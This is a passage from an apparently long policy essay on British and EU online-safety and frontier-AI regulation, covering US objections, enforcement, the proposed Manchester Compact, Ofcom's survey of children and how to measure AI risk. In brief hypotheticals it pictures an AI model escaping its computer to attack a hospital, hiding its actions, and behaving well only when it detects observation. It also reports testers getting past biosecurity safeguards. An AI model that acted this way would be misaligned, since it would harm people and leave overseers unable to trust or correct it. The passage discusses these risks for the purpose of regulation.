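Europeans reply that every country sets conditions for foreign companies that do business there. The United States did so when it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or close its American business. A platform can keep its American rules for American users, and a site operator who objects to British law can block British visitors. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws, and the Commission's fine on X concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. If regulators had no authority over foreign companies, any company could escape the law by moving abroad.

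The European reply is better on the law. Platforms choose to apply one set of rules worldwide because it is cheaper, and that choice shouldn't require regulators to stop protecting their own public. But the Americans are right about Breton's letter. Although the Commission presented it as Breton's own initiative and he resigned the next month, a company can't safely ignore the official who oversees its fines. Officials who enforce these laws should not be allowed to comment on particular lawful broadcasts.

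The committee also complained, reasonably, that the Commission's decision on X would require the company to give researchers data about Americans. Researchers' access to data under the DSA is meant for studying risks in the EU, so the Commission could limit such requests to data needed for that purpose.

### Did the pressure change enforcement?

Both regulators have continued to act against American companies since the visa bans. Ofcom has fined 4chan, beaten Meta and X in court and opened an investigation of Meta. The Commission has put ChatGPT in the DSA's top tier and issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms.

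It is harder to tell whether pressure made the Commission slower or gentler. Its first three fines under the DSA went to X, which is American, and to Temu and AliExpress, which are Chinese. X's case was the second longest of the three overall. But the Commission took almost 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision on X, compared with ten for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. That period included Trump's return to office and the tariff talks.

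X also received the smallest fine in euros but probably the largest relative to revenue, so the fines could be cited as evidence of bias in either direction. The House committee puts X's fine slightly below the legal maximum of 6% of revenue, while the fines on AliExpress and Temu were each less than 0.5% of their parent companies' revenue. Part of this gap exists because the comparison uses the revenue of X alone but of the whole parent group for AliExpress and Temu.

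Three decisions are too few to settle the question, particularly when only one involved an American company. The breaches also differed, and buying an unsafe toy from Temu and testing it is easier than proving that a platform harmed public debate. Nobody outside the Commission can see the cases it decided not to open. The Commission left the more political parts of the X case, on illegal content and disinformation, out of its first decision, perhaps because it was cautious about Washington or perhaps because those parts were harder to prove. Public deadlines for each stage of a case would make political delays easier to notice, and the AI Office should have them from the start.

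### Do AI safety rules avoid the free-speech objection?

Frontier AI rules avoid much of the charge of censorship made against the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on anyone's political opinions, and neither does requiring companies to protect model weights from theft. American states have passed similar rules. California also requires incident reports, so it would be inconsistent to call only the EU's requirement censorship.

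But the protection isn't complete, because the GRANITE Act's definition of censorship includes forced disclosures that would chill speech and conflict with the First Amendment if an American government required them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, finding that those parts probably compelled speech unlawfully. A report on how a model handles pathogens is closer to ordinary product safety, but a developer could try the same argument. The EU's code also asks developers to assess "harmful manipulation", and that requirement is much easier to present as a rule about opinions than one about cyberattacks.

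American politicians already include AI companies in the debate over free speech. In September 2026, a Senate committee passed a bill against government pressure on companies that carry speech, and the bill covers providers of AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. The bill concerns American officials, but politicians could easily apply the same reasoning to European ones. The AI Office would be wise to bring its first cases on weapons, cyberattacks or security, and to keep them separate from DSA cases about what ChatGPT tells voters.

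The objection about overreach is stronger for frontier AI than for platforms. British children are safer when a pornographic site blocks Britain, but a model withdrawn from Britain can still escape from a computer in California and break into a hospital in Leeds. A British or European safety rule only works if it changes what the developer does everywhere, including inside its own offices. So regulators can't answer, as they do about platforms, that a foreign company may do as it likes at home. They have to argue that they are justified in regulating what a developer does abroad because it can endanger people in their own countries.

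### What Europe and Britain can still use

A government's most obvious source of influence over a foreign company is access to customers. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $5 billion in the EU and $1 billion in Britain, and a safety rule would cost it $1.5 billion a year. It would accept the rule to stay in the EU but would leave Britain to avoid it. If both imposed the same rule, the developer would have $6 billion to lose. Britain therefore gains a lot of influence by matching its requirements to the EU's, although it has less freedom to write its own.

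A local presence also helps regulators enforce the rules. Under the AI Act, a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if it publishes the weights. Several American developers also have staff and property in London or Dublin. A Chinese company that gives its model away may have no representative, staff or property in Europe. If it ignored the rules, regulators would have to turn to the cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that use it. That would limit commercial use in Europe but wouldn't stop people from running private copies.

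Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Britain could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the civil service unless the developer lets the AI Security Institute test its models before release. Britain wouldn't need to claim authority over a foreign company, since the developer would agree to the terms in a contract. But the contracts would have to be valuable enough for developers to accept the condition, and a government that depends on one supplier can't make a very convincing threat to leave.

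Controlling access to computing power would give Britain and the EU only limited leverage over foreign AI developers. They can set conditions for data centres on their territory, but developers can train elsewhere, and Trump has already threatened to restrict chip exports. Europe also has ASML, a Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Restricting sales of those machines to put pressure on an ally would invite retaliation and hurt European chip buyers, so it is realistic only as part of an agreement that includes the United States.

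### The Manchester Compact and a British AI law

The British government is trying to get an international agreement. In September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

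- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies that want their models tested.

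Burnham did not pair the Compact with a British law on frontier AI. The only bill in the Prime Minister's Office announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill should help hospitals withstand attacks, but it does not address how developers train and test their models.

There is a good argument for seeking an international agreement before passing a law. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there could cover nearly every frontier developer, while a British law might only drive some of them out of Britain. The US government would also find it much harder to attack a rule as foreign interference after accepting it.

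Such agreements are usually vague. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it was not binding. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant government can remove the most useful terms. The Compact's third aim, independent checks, would be easy to weaken. A country might accept inspectors in principle and then refuse to let them see anything its companies or armed forces consider secret.

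Waiting for an agreement may also take too long. If the G20 agrees on principles in late 2027, and ministers only then start on a law that takes as long as the OSA did, Britain won't have a full set of rules for frontier AI until about 2035.

Britain could negotiate and legislate at the same time. A short bill could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models from any developer with staff or customers in Britain, and require those developers to report serious incidents. Ministers could add the Compact's standards later. The law would cover Google DeepMind from the first day, and Burnham could show other G20 governments a working example of what he wants them to sign.

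## Whether users became safer

Britain could more easily offer other governments a model for AI regulation if the OSA had clearly reduced harm, but the best evidence so far is disappointing. In October 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the act's children's duties began. It called this "concerning", according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running list of developments by the law firm Reed Smith.

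### Ofcom's survey of children

The finding appeared in Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the OSA requires at least every three years. The report draws on a survey that Ofcom first ran before the duties began in July 2025. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, compares the survey's first two rounds.

Researchers questioned 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025, and 1,625 in November and December. They recruited the children through their parents, from an online panel. Each child said which of 18 to 20 listed kinds of harmful content they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. The list follows the OSA's categories. The most serious group, which platforms must prevent children from seeing, is pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

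| What children recalled from the past four weeks | Before the duties | After the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Content in the most serious group | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Content they found inappropriate and upsetting (a general question, without the list) | 29% | 24% |

Only the last row shows an improvement. Ofcom thinks this may mean that children see less of the very worst content, but it could also mean that they have got used to such content.

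### What the survey can and can't show

The survey is large enough to rule out a big improvement in its main measure. If the two groups were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change from 70% to 73% would run from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.2. The real interval is somewhat wider because Ofcom weights the answers, but the survey would still have detected a fall of ten points.

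But the main measure counts how many children saw any harmful content, so it misses changes in how much each child saw. A girl who saw 20 posts about extreme dieting in spring and five in autumn counts as exposed both times. Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) had asked for data on how often children encounter such content, which would help show these changes. One reason to doubt that the measure missed a large improvement is that exposed children recalled nearly five types of harmful content in both rounds. That number would probably have fallen if they had seen far fewer posts.

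The survey also can't show what would have happened without the Act. As with the age checks on pornography sites, Ofcom has no unaffected group in the UK for comparison. Spring 2025 was an imperfect baseline, because the duties on illegal content had just begun and companies had known for years that the children's duties were coming. Instagram, for example, had introduced its restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024. If changes like that reduced exposure before spring 2025, the survey didn't measure the reduction.

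The survey also relies on children's memory, and a summer of news about online safety might have made them more likely to recognise content as harmful. Ofcom argues that the trend is still reliable because children interpret the questions in much the same way each time. That is probably right for pornography but less certain for bullying. Ofcom's tracking software does not rely on memory, but it records how long children spend on TikTok, not what TikTok shows them.

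### Is the Act failing?

Less than two weeks after the October report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped shape the Act about the report's findings. Damian Collins took them as a sign that the Act had not delivered, and blamed Ofcom's narrow reading of its powers rather than the Act itself. Lorna Woods thought it was too early to judge, because the codes had come late and enforcement was only beginning. Sir Jeremy Wright said that harms "multiply all the time", so the flat figures may mean that protection is only just keeping up.

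There is some evidence for Wright's view. Ofcom found in November 2026 that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, while a survey the previous winter found that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 had used AI at all. The surveys differ, so this comparison is rough. AI has also made child abuse images more common, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*. But Ofcom asked about the same familiar harms in both rounds of its survey, such as bullying and eating disorders, so new kinds of harm wouldn't keep those figures up. Wright's explanation holds for them only if the amount of such content people post grew about as fast as platforms got better at hiding it. Platforms could show whether this happened by giving figures on how much they blocked and how much got through, but without those figures his explanation would fit almost any result.

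Woods's explanation fits the evidence best. Ofcom did not open its first OSA investigation of Meta until October 2026, after the nine months were over, so the survey mostly measured what large platforms did without being forced. It also found that personalised feeds were still the most common route to harmful content (35% of exposed children, compared with 37% before). Slaughter and May reports that in May 2026 Ofcom said TikTok and YouTube had not committed to any significant changes to reduce the harmful content they serve to children. A large fall in exposure would have been surprising while two of the most popular feeds stayed much the same. But "too early" will no longer be a good explanation if Ofcom forces changes to those feeds and the figures still don't improve. It would then be hard to avoid concluding that the approach doesn't work.

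### What companies changed

Codes, fines and risk assessments are outputs that regulators and companies produce, while less harm is an outcome. The many changes in company conduct fall between the two.

The most visible change is the spread of age checks. Among children with social media profiles, the share who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% in July 2025 to 51% in January 2026. Of those, 28% had come across facial scanning, up from 5%. Smaller services have changed too. Mega, which runs the file-sharing service Transfer.it, redid its risk assessment and began matching uploads against known abuse images after Ofcom raised concerns. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) credits its staff with persuading several sites that host harmful content to check ages or block the UK. Ofcom has an interest in claiming credit, but it is hard to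 see why else a site would block only UK visitors.

Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, claims "significant safety improvements" on the large platforms, particularly against grooming, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. Meta promised to extend some of its controls on sensitive content. In surveys and focus groups run by Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, parents and children aged 9 to 16 reported more safety features and age checks, but said that the checks were easy to get around and that children still came across harmful content, according to a summary by ESCB (2026), a local child protection board.

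Companies' own accounts of their progress are less reliable. Ofcom surveyed 125 services, and 59% said they had mostly or fully implemented the Act. Only 67% had completed a risk assessment for illegal content, the first thing the Act requires. In another review, no service rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content (Wired-Gov, *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*). Yet 14% of the children Ofcom surveyed had seen such content within a four-week period.

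Children's reports of harmful content show how outputs can improve without outcomes improving. After the duties began, 27% of the children who reported harmful content said the platform told them it would look into it, up from 13%. But platforms removed less of the content that children reported, according to Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*. A regulator that counted only replies would have recorded a success and missed the fall in removals. That fall may not be real, however, because only about 100 children in the second round had reported anything.

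Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, seems to want to avoid this mistake. He told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that success is "not a scorecard of how many days we have had in court", and that Ofcom has to "share some metrics" on what is happening to people. He also said that X has changed. Ofcom could test that claim with its own survey, in which 61% of the children who used X at the end of 2025 said they had seen harmful content there, about the same as on TikTok. It could also register test accounts as 13-year-olds, record the first 1,000 posts each platform recommends, and publish the number of harmful ones every quarter. That would measure the feeds directly, without relying on anyone's memory or on company figures.

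### Results under the DSA

The DSA has also changed products. TikTok withdrew its rewards for watching videos, and Meta agreed to make illegal posts easier to report. There is much less evidence on whether Europeans see harmful content less often as a result.

In 2025 a project led by Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organisation, rated samples of posts on subjects such as health and migration in four EU countries. It judged about 20% of the sampled TikTok posts to be false or misleading, compared with about 2% on LinkedIn. Later rounds can show whether platforms improve, but the first ratings came two years after the DSA began applying to the largest platforms, so the project can't show what the law had already changed.

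There is better evidence for an older German law, which fined platforms for failing to remove illegal posts and which the DSA has largely replaced. The economists Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law took effect. Hate crimes against refugees also fell more in places where the far right used social media more. Comparing places gave the economists a less affected group to measure against, which Ofcom lacks. But the law punished platforms over individual posts, so we can learn little from its success about whether risk assessments work.

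### Measuring safety when disasters are rare

Regulators can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe by surveying the public. Suppose a country passes a law on frontier AI and has no catastrophe for five years. With 95% confidence, that rules out only a yearly risk above 45%, because at that level of risk there would still be about a one in 20 chance of five years without a catastrophe (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 1% a year, the country would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Regulators therefore have to use indirect measures of risk, each of which can mislead them.

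Incident and near-miss reports, which some AI laws already require, are the closest measure of real harm, but the number of reports depends on how hard developers look. Suppose a developer's models cause 100 serious incidents in a year and its monitoring catches 20% of them. The next year, better safeguards cut the incidents to 50 and better monitoring catches 80%. Reports double from 20 to 40 even though incidents have halved. A regulator can correct for this if it knows the detection rate, which it can estimate by planting test incidents and counting how many are caught. It also has to adjust for how widely the models are used, since ten times as many AI agents could cause more accidents even if each is safer. And fewer accidents may not mean less risk from a model that hides what it is doing.

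Evaluation results are easier to compare. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Such times are a good measure because they reflect the safeguards and not just the model's ability, which will keep rising regardless of the law. But once someone publishes a method, the next attacker needs only seconds to copy it, and developers can train a model to do well on known tests. The AI Act's enforcement can't explain the improvement, because it began only in August 2026.

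Security tests are better at exposing weak defenses than at confirming strong ones. If a hired team steals a model's weights, the developer clearly has a problem, but a team that fails may only have run out of time. A foreign intelligence service could spend two years on the theft and bribe an employee, which a company is unlikely to let its testers do.

Delayed or altered releases may be the best evidence that an assessment affects decisions, but they are easy to fake. A developer that needs another month to fix its billing system can call the delay a safety measure. A careful developer might also build its safeguards early and never need a delay. The AI Office could partly address these problems by having each developer file its planned release date and safeguards before the final tests, then explain any changes. If developers filed 30 plans and changed none of them, the AI Office would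 have good reason to ask whether anyone was using the test results.

These substitutes are more convincing together than separately, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is being observed could make most of them misleading at once.

### What to record before the rules start

Ofcom at least had a survey from before the children's duties. A government planning an AI law should record four things before it takes effect:

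- serious incidents per million hours of work by AI agents, with the share of planted incidents that the developer's monitoring found
- the time an outside team with a fixed budget needs to get past each model's main safeguards
- the results of attempts to steal model weights, with the limits placed on the testers
- the planned and actual date and safeguards of each release, with the reasons for any change

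A missing baseline is easier to fill in later for AI than for social media, because a developer can keep an old model and its safeguards. Ofcom can't go back and measure what TikTok recommended in 2023, but testers who devise a better test can run it on an old AI model as well as a new one. The law should require developers to keep these copies securely for several years. Records of incidents and release decisions can't be recreated this way, so requiring developers to keep them is more urgent.

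The EU is late to collect a baseline, because its duties for frontier models began in August 2025. New York has until 1 January 2027. Britain has no frontier law yet, so the AI Security Institute could start collecting a baseline now from the developers that already let it test their models. Ofcom has made a start on chatbots, whose British rules are due in 2027. It tested AI and traditional search tools by looking for pornography, and Reed Smith reports that 20.3% of the searches turned up sites that seemed neither to check ages nor to block British visitors. Ofcom ran the tests through developer interfaces rather than the products children use, so the figure doesn't show what children see. Before the new duties begin, Ofcom should repeat the tests on the consumer versions and publish how large a fall in the percentage it would count as success.
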